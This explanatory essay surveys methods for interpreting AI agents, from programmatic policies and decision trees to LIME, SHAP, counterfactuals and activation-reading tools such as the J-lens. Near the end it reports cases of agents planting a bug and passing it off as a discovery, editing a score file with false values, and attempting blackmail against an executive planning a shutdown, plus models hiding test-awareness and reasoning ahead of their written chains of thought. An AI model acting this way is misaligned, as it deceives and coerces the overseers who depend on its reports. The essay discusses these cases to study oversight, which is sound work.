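A decision tree is a simple kind of program. A programmatic policy can also include arithmetic, named subroutines or loops, which lets it express compactly what a tree would need many branches for. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print one for a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With $x$ for the car's position and $v$ for its speed, the program calculates three scores:

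$$\begin{aligned}
\text{left} &= 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575\\
\text{coast} &= -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.63\\
\text{right} &= -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054
\end{aligned}$$

and takes the action with the highest score. Near the bottom of the valley, at $x = -0.5$, a car moving right at 0.03 gets scores of about −0.83, 0.15 and 0.68, so it accelerates to the right. A car moving left at the same speed gets 1.02, −1.21 and 0.19, so it accelerates to the left. In both cases the program pushes the car the way it is already going, which is how a child gets a swing to go higher.

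Anyone with a calculator can check every step of this program. But it doesn't mention swings or momentum, so a reader has to try a few values to understand the idea behind it. Swartout's complaint about the digitalis program also applies to learned policies, which contain the procedure but not the reason for it.

Programs are also difficult to learn. The number of possible programs is huge, and changing a single line can ruin a good policy, so training can't improve a program in small steps as it can a network. Bastani and colleagues note that one early method for imitating a network with a program did worse than networks even at cart-pole. Other methods don't need a network to imitate, but according to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they rely either on building blocks that experts carefully designed for the task or on a language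 model to explain what the program has learned.

### Deciding from named concepts

The policies above all start from inputs with a clear meaning, such as speed. A camera image provides only pixels, and a rule about the brightness of one pixel would be hard to interpret. Concept-based models therefore use one part to predict named concepts from the raw input and another to choose an action based on those concepts. In SCoBots, a game-playing example, the second part is a set of readable rules.

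Researchers at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional applied a related idea to a robotaxi and published the work in *Nature* in September 2026. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) describes the problem of a car that suddenly stops on a clear road without anyone inside knowing why. The car's planner is a neural network that turns data from cameras and laser sensors into a path to follow. The new method, CW-Net, adds a module in the middle of the planner. The module predicts concepts such as "close to cyclist" and forces the last stage of the planner to use them (MIT News, *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, 2026). The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled driving scenes and also trained it to mimic the original planner's driving.

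CW-Net belongs with the concept-based models because its concepts feed into the decision rather than just describing it. But it makes only one layer of the planner readable. A network still works out whether the car is close to a cyclist, and a passenger can't follow how. Requiring the last stage to use the concepts is also a weaker guarantee than letting it use only the concepts. If other information reaches that stage, the displayed concepts may be true but leave out part of the reason for the decision.

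One of the road tests shows why even a single layer is worth having. The car kept stopping as it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that it had seen him. The concepts revealed that the planner wasn't set up properly to detect the cyclist and had chosen a path that would have hit him. The car stopped because a separate emergency system braked when it got too close. The driver's prediction had been right for the wrong reason, and relying on it at a higher speed could have been disastrous. (The researchers also tested whether the explanations helped people predict the car's behaviour, and report that they did.)

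### How much performance readability costs

Kohler and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on the trade-off for agents. They trained about 40,000 policies to imitate expert networks on 16 tasks: eight simple control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games. The policies were linear formulas like those for the car, decision trees, "oblique" trees whose tests combine several inputs, or very small neural networks.

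Testing 40,000 policies on human readers would be impractical, so the researchers measured readability by computer. They rewrote each policy as plain Python with every operation spelled out, then recorded how long the program took to choose an action and its size in bytes. They used the time as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision by hand, and the size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. The two measures can rank policies in opposite orders. A tree is fast because each decision follows only one path through it, but it can take up more space than a small network with a similar number of adjustable values.

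These measures agree with earlier studies in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. They are still rough, since a program's running time is the same whether its variables have helpful or meaningless names.

On the simple control problems, the imitators almost always matched the experts. On the robots and Atari games they fell short on average, although that average includes even the tiniest policies, and only about 400 of the 40,000 policies were for Atari. No one form was best on every task. A small network offered the best balance on a moon-landing task, and a tree did on Pong, where the less readable policies did worse. None of the imitators solved Seaquest, an Atari game whose state is 180 numbers. The number of values in the state was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be, by a wide margin when the researchers measured readability by time.

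Whether a readable policy loses performance also depends on whether it is compared with a fixed threshold or with its teacher. Kohler and colleagues count half-cheetah as solved at a reward of 3,000, and some fairly readable policies reach that. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, trained a tree for the same task that earned 5,023, but its teacher earned 8,898. On another walking task, their tree earned 1,815 and its teacher 3,917. On most of their simpler tasks the tree came close to its teacher, and on one version of the moon-landing task it did much better, earning 233 to the teacher's 149.

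So Rudin's claim holds for small control problems but looks doubtful for robots with many joints and games with many objects. Under her proposed rule, a company could not use an opaque network for a problem like cart-pole, but it could probably justify one for Seaquest until somebody finds a better readable policy.

### When a tree is too large to follow

A 769-node tree is explicit but not easy to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* argues that deep VIPER trees aren't simulatable, because people can't carry out the computation themselves. That seems too strong for a single decision. In the comparison on Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues limited trees to a depth of 16, so one move takes at most 16 comparisons, which is tedious but possible. Predicting how the agent will play in general would mean keeping hundreds of branches in mind,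 and Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle only about seven things at once. A game also has many moves, and tracing the comparisons behind each one doesn't explain why the agent won.

Ringer and Tokic try to shrink trees after training. They start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves, the endpoints that specify an action. Their best method counts how often the agent visits each part of the tree, removes a batch of the least visited parts, and runs the agent again. If the reward stays high enough, the method keeps the change. Otherwise it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately, to find the few parts that were essential. It records every accepted change, so a reviewer can later see how each cut affected performance.

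They call the check a non-inferiority test. In medicine, this is a statistical test of whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Here it is just a minimum average reward, which changes as pruning continues. Suppose the original tree has an average reward of 200, each cut may lower that by at most 10, and the absolute minimum is 160. The first cut must keep the reward at 190 or above. If the reward drops to exactly 190, the minimum for the next cut is 180, and so on down to 160. Cuts that each pass the check can therefore together lower the reward by a fifth.

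The averages are also noisy. On another version of the moon-landing task, the full tree of 1,024 leaves earned 90% of its teacher's reward. The pruned tree earned 52% with 116 leaves but 78% with 32. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning sometimes helps by removing branches that fit the training data too closely, but rewards on this task varied so much between runs that chance may explain part of the rise from 52% to 78%. They didn't ask anyone to read the trees, and they acknowledge that a larger tree with clear questions may be easier to understand than a smaller one.

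Pruning can also remove a rule that matters only in rare cases, because mishandling those cases hardly changes the average reward. If only one airline passenger in 500 cancels late with a covered reason, a pruning method based on visits and average reward could remove the question about insurance and still pass its own test. The result would be the faulty refund agent described earlier, although an auditor who read the pruned tree would notice that the question was missing.

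### Agents built on language models

None of these experiments used an agent built on a large language model. The tree experiments cover games, simulated robots and simple control problems, where the state is a fixed list of numbers and the agent chooses among a few actions or sets a few motors. A refund agent's state includes everything the passenger has written and the lookup tools have returned, and its next action may be any sentence. If 180 numbers were too many for the imitators in Seaquest, a conversation is unlikely to be easier for them.

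Developers could still try the approach on one part of such an agent. They could collect many refund cases, record the four facts that the rules depend on and the language model's decision in each, and train a decision tree to imitate the model. With four yes-or-no questions, the tree needs at most 16 leaves, and the airline could then let it make these decisions in place of the language model. These rules are simple enough that the airline could also have written the tree by hand.

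The more useful result might be the cases where the tree and the language model disagree. If the model grants refunds to passengers who sound angry, no tree built on the four facts can reproduce that behavior. The mismatches would show the developers that something else was influencing the decision, but not what it was.

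## Explaining an opaque agent from the outside

When no readable policy performs well enough, developers can keep the opaque agent and explain it with a separate program, which usually varies the agent's inputs and records how its outputs change. Rudin rejects such post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. People who favour post-hoc explanations think that an airline or a hospital should use whichever system makes the fewest mistakes, and treat explaining it as a separate problem.

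### The DARPA programme

The best-known sponsor of this approach is DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe a four-year programme that began in May 2017. Eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The intended users included intelligence analysts, who decide which of a system's recommendations to pursue, and operators, who decide which missions to give an autonomous vehicle.

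DARPA's programme started from a supposed trade-off between performance and explainability. Gunning and Aha draw it as a graph in which neural networks perform best and are the hardest to explain, while decision trees are the reverse. They call the graph "notional", so it illustrates a belief rather than measurements, and Rudin calls that belief a myth. DARPA funded three responses. "Deep explanation" changes a neural network so that it learns features that are easier to explain. "Interpretable models" are structured models that developers use in place of the network. "Model induction" infers an approximate explanation of any model by experimenting on it from outside, and is the only one of the three that leaves the original system unchanged.

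Matt Turek, who took over the programme in 2019, summarised its results in a 2021 presentation. About 12,700 people took part in the user studies, 1,900 of them under supervision. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and they improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need help. Some teams also used explanations to improve the system itself. One method checked whether an image classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as in training, and raised its accuracy on photographs of birds from 82.3% to 85.0%, a modest gain where a strict trade-off between explainability and accuracy would have meant a loss.

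Another study gave radiologists examples that explained how an algorithm detected a collapsed lung. They became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. This is a success for simulatability, but patients would presumably benefit more from better diagnosis.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", in 2016. It explains one decision by fitting a simple model around it:

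1. The program makes many altered copies of the case.
2. It runs the opaque model on each copy and records the score.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are close to the original case.
4. It fits a weighted sum of the features to the scores, and reports the weights as the explanation.

If $f(z_i)$ is the opaque model's score for copy $z_i$ and $\pi(z_i)$ is the copy's closeness to the original, the program looks for the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

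$$\sum_i \pi(z_i)\,\bigl(f(z_i) - b - w \cdot z_i\bigr)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The last term discourages large weights. It makes no difference to the point of the example below, which leaves it out.

The result depends on which passengers count as close to ours. Suppose a neural network has learned the three refund rules perfectly and outputs 1 for a refund and 0 for a refusal. Our passenger has insurance, but the other three facts are false for her. A program could compare her only with the four imaginary passengers who differ from her in one fact, or it could give equal weight to all sixteen combinations of facts.

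| Fact | Weight from single changes | Weight from all sixteen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | 1 | 0.375 |
| Cancelled by the airline | 1 | 0.375 |
| Insured | 0 | 0.125 |
| Reason covered | 1 | 0.125 |

In the first column, her reason matters as much as the timing and her insurance doesn't matter at all. In the second, her reason matters a third as much as the timing and as much as her insurance. Both columns correctly describe the same network because they measure different things, but a passenger who sees only one can't tell what it measures.

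### SHAP

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) separates local methods like LIME from methods that compare the case with a baseline, such as the average over the training data. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) is a baseline method. It divides the difference between the average score and the score for this case among the features, using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players.

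Let $v(S)$ be the model's average score when the program fixes the features in the set $S$ at the passenger's values and fills in the rest from other passengers. With $n$ features, feature $i$ gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is how much the score changes when the program adds feature $i$, and the fraction turns the sum into an average over every order in which the program could add the features.

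Suppose a different network scores refund requests between 0 and 1 from just two features, the hours since booking and whether the passenger has insurance. For our passenger, the score is 0.40 given neither feature, 0.20 given only her hours, 0.50 given only her insurance status, and 0.10 given both.

| Order | Change from hours | Change from insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Hours first | −0.20 | −0.10 |
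| Insurance first | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | −0.30 | 0 |

The two values add up to −0.30, the whole difference between 0.40 and 0.10. But insurance gets 0 even though it changes the score in both orders, because the two changes cancel.

The 0 can hide an effect of insurance that the passenger would want to know about. Suppose half of the other passengers have insurance, and insurance is unrelated to when people cancel. The 0.20 is then the average of the scores for an insured and an uninsured passenger who cancel as late as ours. The insured passenger's score is 0.10, so the uninsured passenger's must be 0.30. Our passenger's score would therefore triple if she had no insurance. An employee who reads the 0 as "insurance made no difference" would miss this strange fault in the refund agent.

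Computing exact values also becomes slow as the number of features grows. Two features require four averages, one for each set of features, but the number of sets doubles with each further feature, so 20 features require more than a million. In practice, programs estimate the values from a sample of sets. For images, they hide groups of pixels instead of single ones.

### Counterfactual methods

A counterfactual method searches for the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. If $x$ is the passenger's case and $d$ measures how much one case differs from another, it looks for the altered case $x'$ that solves

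$$\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{such that } f(x') = \text{grant}.$$

If $d$ is the number of changed facts and the network follows the refund rules, three answers tie at a distance of one: an earlier cancellation, a cancelled flight, and a covered reason. A developer can break the tie by giving the changes different weights, or by ruling out changes that the passenger can't make.

A counterfactual is a much narrower claim than a set of weights, and anyone who can run the network can check it with one query. For the faulty refund agent that never checks insurance, the search would return two answers instead of three, but someone would have to compare them with the rules to notice the missing one.

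The altered case is harder to define for an agent. If the passenger had been ill, she would have written different messages, and the agent might have asked her for a medical certificate. A program could edit the stored conversation and repeat only the last step, or start again with a simulated passenger who is ill. The two methods might produce different decisions. Saulières (2026) writes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that counterfactual methods are still under-represented in research on agents that learn from rewards.

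### Software

Open-source Python libraries provide all of these methods, so developers rarely have to program them from scratch.

| Library | What it accepts | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A function that returns scores, with a sample of background cases. Faster versions take tree models or neural networks directly | Shapley values |
| LIME | A function that returns the probability of each class, with a table row, a text or an image. Tables also need training data | The weights of the local model |
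| Captum | A neural network built in PyTorch, with the numbers that go into it | Attributions, many of them from the network's gradients |
| DiCE | A trained model, with its training data or the range of each feature | Several counterfactual cases |
| XAITK-Saliency | An image, with a program that classifies it or detects objects in it | A heat map of the image |

XAITK-Saliency is part of a toolkit from the DARPA programme. All five libraries work on one input and one output. To use them on a refund agent, a developer has to pick a single step and express the agent's decision at that step as a number, such as the probability that it calls the refund tool.

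### Methods made for agents

Saulières reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they explain: a whole policy, one sequence of events, or one action.

HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, gives people an impression of a whole policy. Instead of making them watch hours of play, it shows short clips from the states that matter most. It measures the importance of a state by the gap between the best and worst actions available there:

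$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

For an agent that always takes the action it rates highest, HIGHLIGHTS measures a state's importance with the same quantity that VIPER uses to decide which states a tree should learn from. In Pong, a HIGHLIGHTS summary would show the moments when the ball is about to pass the paddle. A variant also avoids filling the summary with clips that look alike.

The $Q$ values are the agent's own estimates, which limits what the summary can reveal. If an agent doesn't recognise a danger, it will estimate about the same reward for every action, and the state will look unimportant. For this reason, a summary of the robotaxi's behaviour might have left out the cyclist it failed to detect.

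A method that measures results can avoid this problem. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes StateMask, which trains a second network alongside the agent's. The second network learns when it can replace the agent's action with a random one while affecting the final reward as little as possible. The steps where it keeps the agent's action are the critical ones. A developer can then see which steps decided the outcome, but not why the agent acted as it did in them.

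Reward decomposition does explain single actions. Developers often build a reward out of parts that represent different aims. If they also train the agent to estimate each part separately, its expected reward becomes a sum,

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a),$$

and anyone can see which part favoured which action. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, use such an agent to tilt the antennas of simulated mobile-phone masts. At each step it earns 0.6 if the signal is strong enough and 0.4 if it is clear enough. Suppose the agent's estimates for one antenna are as follows (the numbers are invented).

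| Action | From strength | From clarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt up | 5.1 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| Leave it | 4.5 | 2.4 | 6.9 |

The agent tilts the antenna up because it predicts a gain of 0.6 from strength and a loss of 0.4 from clarity. This explanation is faithful in a way that LIME's isn't, because the agent chooses by comparing the totals of these same numbers. But developers have to plan for this kind of explanation during training, so they can't apply it to a finished agent from outside. It also doesn't explain why the agent predicts a stronger signal.

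Madumal and colleagues use causal models to address that last question. Each model is a diagram in which arrows, labeled with the agent's actions, connect each quantity to the quantities it affects. In a strategy game, for example, the action "build barracks" increases the number of barracks, which increases the number of soldiers, which increases the enemy's losses. A person draws the diagram, and a program estimates the strength of each effect from records of play. To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from the action to the reward. To answer a "why not" question, it also follows the arrows from the alternative action and compares the two.

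Such an explanation gives the purpose of an action, as the BDI agents' explanations did earlier. But the diagram is a model of the game, not of the agent's network. It can show correctly that barracks lead to victories even if the agent builds them out of a habit that happened to help it win in training. CAMEL, from a team in the DARPA programme, models the system itself. Gunning and Aha report that it looks for familiar concepts in the system's internal representation, adds and removes them in experiments, and builds a causal model of their effect on the system's behaviour. This requires access to the system's internals, so CAMEL isn't purely an outside method.

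### Turning an explanation into rules

People who read "I tilt the antenna up when the signal is weak" will probably expect the agent to do so every time the signal is weak. Terra and colleagues base a test on this expectation. Their program writes an explanation of a policy and converts the explanation into rules, which they run in the agent's place.

The researchers first record 10,000 steps of the agent's behavior. A language model translates a question such as "When will you tilt up?" into a database query that finds the matching steps. The program converts each measurement into a level, such as "low" or "medium", and groups similar states. Within each group it keeps the most frequent states, and if a measurement has the same level in all of them, the explanation includes that level. Fixed templates produce the final text. The researchers also tried having language models write it, but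 the models left out some information.

The conversion into rules uses the same conditions. If a condition appears in the explanation of more than one action, the rules give priority to the action that the agent took more often when the condition held. If a state matches no condition, the rules use the nearest one. The researchers can then measure how often the rules give the same action as the agent, and how much reward the rules earn by themselves.

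These two measures can disagree. In cart-pole, averaged over the settings of the first experiment, the rules matched 73% of the agent's actions but earned only about 17% of the highest reward recorded for that task, because a few wrong moves are enough to drop the pole. With the antennas the disagreement went the other way:

| | Actions that match the agent's | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
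| The agent | – | 0.554 |
| Rules with two levels | 70% | 0.544 |
| Rules with six levels | 80% | 0.505 |

The simpler rules earned 98% of the agent's reward but chose a different action from the agent about three times in ten. They might be a reasonable replacement for the agent, but they describe its behavior poorly. The six-level rules describe its behavior better but perform the task worse. Anyone using this test has to decide beforehand whether they want to explain the agent or replace it.

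Even the better rules were wrong about one action in five, so Rudin's objection to approximate explanations still applies. The explanations are also long, with about 20 conditions in the antenna task, each of which may involve five measurements. The researchers evaluated them only by computer, without asking anyone to read them. Still, most written explanations are never tested in a way that could show they are wrong, whereas developers can measure how often these rules match the agent's actions and try to improve the result. Adjusting the boundaries between levels, for example, raised the share of matching actions in the antenna task from 79% to 80%.

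### The case for keeping the black box

The best argument for explaining agents from the outside is that some tasks have no readable alternative. None of Kohler and colleagues' readable policies solved Seaquest, and no decision tree can hold a conversation with a passenger. If an opaque agent makes fewer mistakes than any readable one, replacing it harms the people affected by the extra mistakes, who may not feel that a clear explanation makes up for the harm.

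Outside methods also need very little access. An auditor who can submit cases and read the decisions can test a product whose maker won't reveal how it works. She can run the same cases on next year's version, even if it uses a completely different network. Unlike an agent's own account of its reasons, the results don't depend on the agent's honesty.

Rudin's objection to imperfect imitations applies to LIME and to Terra and colleagues' rules, since both rely on a second model that imitates the agent. It doesn't apply to counterfactuals, which are claims about the agent itself. For example, two queries can check the claim that "the agent refuses this passenger, and would grant the refund if her reason were illness". Defenders of outside methods can therefore accept her objection and still keep much of their position.

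Turek reports that people used an explanation tool to find image classifiers that someone had secretly trained to make mistakes whenever a certain pattern appeared. As of September 2020, a person with the tool did better at this than the automated detectors alone.

### What attribution cannot reveal

The zero for insurance in the SHAP example was no accident of the numbers. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a whole family of methods has this problem. The family consists of all methods with two properties:

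- They are complete: the attributions add up to the difference between the score for this case and the average score over the baseline.
- They are linear: if the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have got alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up how steeply the score changes along a path from a baseline case to the actual one.

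Their proof relies on the fact that these attributions depend partly on how the model behaves far from the case being explained. Suppose a network's score rises with a certain feature near our passenger's case. Someone can change the network's behaviour far from that case until the feature's attribution is 0, while leaving its behaviour near the case unchanged. She can do the same with a network whose score falls with the feature. The two networks respond in opposite ways to a small change in that feature, but its attribution is 0 in both, so nobody can tell from the attribution which network they have.

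The theorem states this in terms of testing. Suppose an employee uses attributions to judge whether a network depends on a feature. Her sensitivity is the probability that she recognises a network that does, and her specificity is the probability that she recognises one that doesn't, each in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1,$$

and she can reach 1 by flipping a coin.

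The theorem concerns the worst case and applies only to models flexible enough to bend in this way, which include most neural networks but not linear models. An attribution may therefore be informative about a particular network, but its reader can't know this without learning more about the network in some other way. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that even for a simple family of curves, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. In their experiments on real data, SHAP and Integrated Gradients mostly did little better than guessing.

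People do draw the conclusions that the theorem undermines. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who used SHAP to study eligibility rules for cancer trials and took values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the survival results. The researchers may have been right about their model, but the attributions alone couldn't establish that.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. Suppose that airline passengers with expensive tickets nearly always have flexible ones. One network might learn to rely on the price and another on the type of ticket, with equal accuracy. A faithful ranking puts the price first for one network and second for the other, so it can change whenever the airline retrains its agent. A stable ranking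 has to be wrong about one of the networks, and calling the two features equal leaves the ranking incomplete. The core of the proof is four lines long, and a computer has checked it.

An auditor who asks whether ticket price influences refunds would then get an answer about one version of the agent, which might not hold for the next version. She would do better to ask about price and ticket type together.

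Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model enough times to find out. The refund rules depend on four yes-or-no facts, so sixteen queries show how a network that uses only those facts behaves in every case. More complicated models need more queries. In one example, Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether altering ten features of a model by 5% can move its score by more than 1%, given that the score can't change too abruptly. About 20,000 queries are enough to detect this over 90% of the time without any false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

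That is practical for a network that scores a case in a fraction of a second. For an agent, each query may be an entire conversation, and the auditor would have to repeat each one several times because the same passenger may get different decisions on different runs. She would also need to run the queries on a copy of the booking system, because tests on the live system would issue real refunds.

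## Reading the agent's internal activity

An auditor who tests an agent from outside learns only about the cases she tries. The refund agent that never checks insurance decides correctly in fifteen of the sixteen combinations of facts, so she could run fifteen tests without finding the fault. If she could follow the calculation inside the agent, she might need only one case to see that it never uses the insurance. People who favour this approach argue that the calculation produced the decision, so anyone who ignores it has to guess at the causes. Following the calculation is difficult because a large network does billions of unlabelled multiplications for each word it writes.

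### From numbers to concepts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a list of thousands of numbers called activations. Each layer uses the list to compute a result, then adds that result to the list. At the first layer, the list records little more than which token it belongs to. After the last layer, a fixed table turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine what the model writes next.

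Researchers look for directions, which are ways of combining the numbers in the list, because a single number rarely means anything by itself. For example, the second number plus the fifth minus the ninth might be high whenever the text is about illness.

A probe is a small classifier that learns such a recipe from examples. A developer could collect 2,000 refund conversations, label each by whether the insurance covers the passenger's reason, and record the activations $h$ at the end of the passenger's message. A program then searches for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make $w \cdot h + b$ positive for covered reasons and negative for the others. If the probe also sorts new conversations correctly, the activations contain information about whether the reason is covered. However, each probe detects only the concept it was trained to find, so developers can miss concepts they didn't think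 to look for.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns a long list of directions $d_i$, called features, and rebuilds each set of activations from a few of them. Training minimises

$$\Bigl\lVert h - \sum_i f_i d_i \Bigr\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i, \qquad f_i \ge 0,$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. Because few concepts are relevant to any one token, this tends to produce features that each respond to one recognisable thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Somebody still has to name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. This step and the cost of training are the method's main drawbacks, according to Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

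Circuit tracing estimates how features affect one another and the output. A program starts from one output, such as the word "refuse", and calculates how much each active feature in the earlier layers raised or lowered that word's score. It then does the same for the features that mattered most, working back to the input, and the results are drawn as a diagram. In the refund agent, one path might run from "change of plans" in the passenger's message, through a feature for reasons that insurance excludes, to "refuse". Each diagram covers only one output for one input. It also relies on a linear approximation of the network's response, so its arrows are hypotheses about causes.

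### Why an intervention is needed

Finding a concept in the activations doesn't show that it affects the decision. In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gives an example from its model Claude. Researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered "Soccer", they could read "Soccer" in its activations. To test whether this concept influenced the answer, they replaced the soccer direction with an equally strong rugby direction and let the model continue. Claude then answered "Rugby".

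Rudin's objection applies to a list of features because the list is only an approximation. As with a counterfactual, the objection largely does not apply to the result of an intervention, because that result is a claim about the network itself.

### The words a model is ready to produce

Gurnee and colleagues, whose work the Anthropic article summarises, wanted to read activations without training a probe for each concept. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, turns the activations at any layer into a ranked list of words. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities, which gives the change in each number at the final layer for a small change in each number at an earlier one. The researchers calculated this table for the same token and all later ones, then averaged it over 1,000 prompts:

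$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, and $t$ and $t'$ are positions in the text. To read the activations $h_\ell$, the method multiplies them by $J_\ell$ and applies the model's final table. The top-ranked words are those that the activations make more likely, immediately or later in the text, across many contexts. The averaging filters out effects peculiar to one prompt.

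Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and at the middle layers the J-lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses "spider" to reach its answer, the researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activations contained and swapped the two amounts. In a toy version with three numbers, where the first is the amount of "spider" and the second is the amount of "ant", $(5, 1, 7)$ would become $(1, 5, 7)$. After the researchers made the swap in Sonnet 4.5, the model answered 6, the number of legs on an ant.

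Across 50 such two-step questions, the exchange produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Exchanging the hidden step worked at earlier layers than exchanging the answer, which suggests that the model used the step before it had calculated the answer. This makes it less likely that the "spider" direction already contained some "8" and that the exchange changed the answer directly.

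Another experiment shows why reading activations alone is not enough to explain a model's behavior. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The J-lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in both tasks, though the word affected only the choice of author. Similarly, a refund agent's activations could contain "not covered" while it refused the passenger a refund for some other reason.

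When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token, performance on two-step reasoning fell to nearly zero at the strongest setting, while performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely dropped. The researchers claim that language models keep a small set of concepts they can report and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. They compare this set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious thought, but take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

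### What the J-lens showed in agents

The paper also applies the J-lens to agents' transcripts. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software, so it decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" at the point where the plan changed and "fake" on the verb "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The J-lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

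These examples are striking, but the researchers chose them and don't report what removing "fake" or "manipulation" would have changed. They did test this kind of removal in a staged scenario in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. The J-lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". Without the intervention, the model wrote that the situation was a test in 71% of runs and never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed directions such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180.

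Anthropic also invited outside experts to comment on the work, and their responses appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, finds the evidence for a store of intermediate results convincing but doubts the blackmail result. He suggests that removing those directions may only stop the model from writing words like "test". Since a model reads its own text as it goes on, the missing words could change its behaviour. He still expects some real effect.

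Nanda and two students also tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. He reports that the core claims held, though some effects were weaker. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the hidden step, so that test couldn't confirm that Qwen used the step. Nanda attributes this to the questions, which were limited to ones this weaker model could answer.

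### When the answer comes before the reasoning

Many models write a chain of thought, a text in which they work toward an answer. If the activations already contain the answer at the start, the text may not show how the model reached it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this on two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, with multiple-choice questions. They cut each chain of thought off at many points and tried to predict the model's eventual answer in three ways:

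- a probe read the activations up to that point;
- the researchers made the model answer immediately;
- another language model read the text so far and reported which answer, if any, it had reached.

Ordinary probes, which read one token at a time, did little better than chance. The successful probes learned which tokens to weight most heavily.

On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall, the probes and the forced answers predicted the model's final answer well from the beginning, long before the reader of the text could. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had assigned a probability above 90% to the model's final answer before the model wrote its first word. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

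The measure of mismatch was how differently the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy changed as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the mismatch was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so GPT-OSS showed some mismatch even on hard questions.

Boppana and colleagues call the early-answer pattern "performative" reasoning. That may be too harsh, because a model that started with a strong first guess and then checked it properly would produce the same pattern. On a question about Python, the probe predicted one answer from the start, and its confidence rose to 90% as DeepSeek-R1 went through the options. Then the model wrote that the question concerned a newer version of the language, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. Changes of mind in the text were also about half as common per step when the probe's confidence was high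 throughout. The experiments show when the answer becomes readable, but the researchers didn't alter any activations to find out what caused it.

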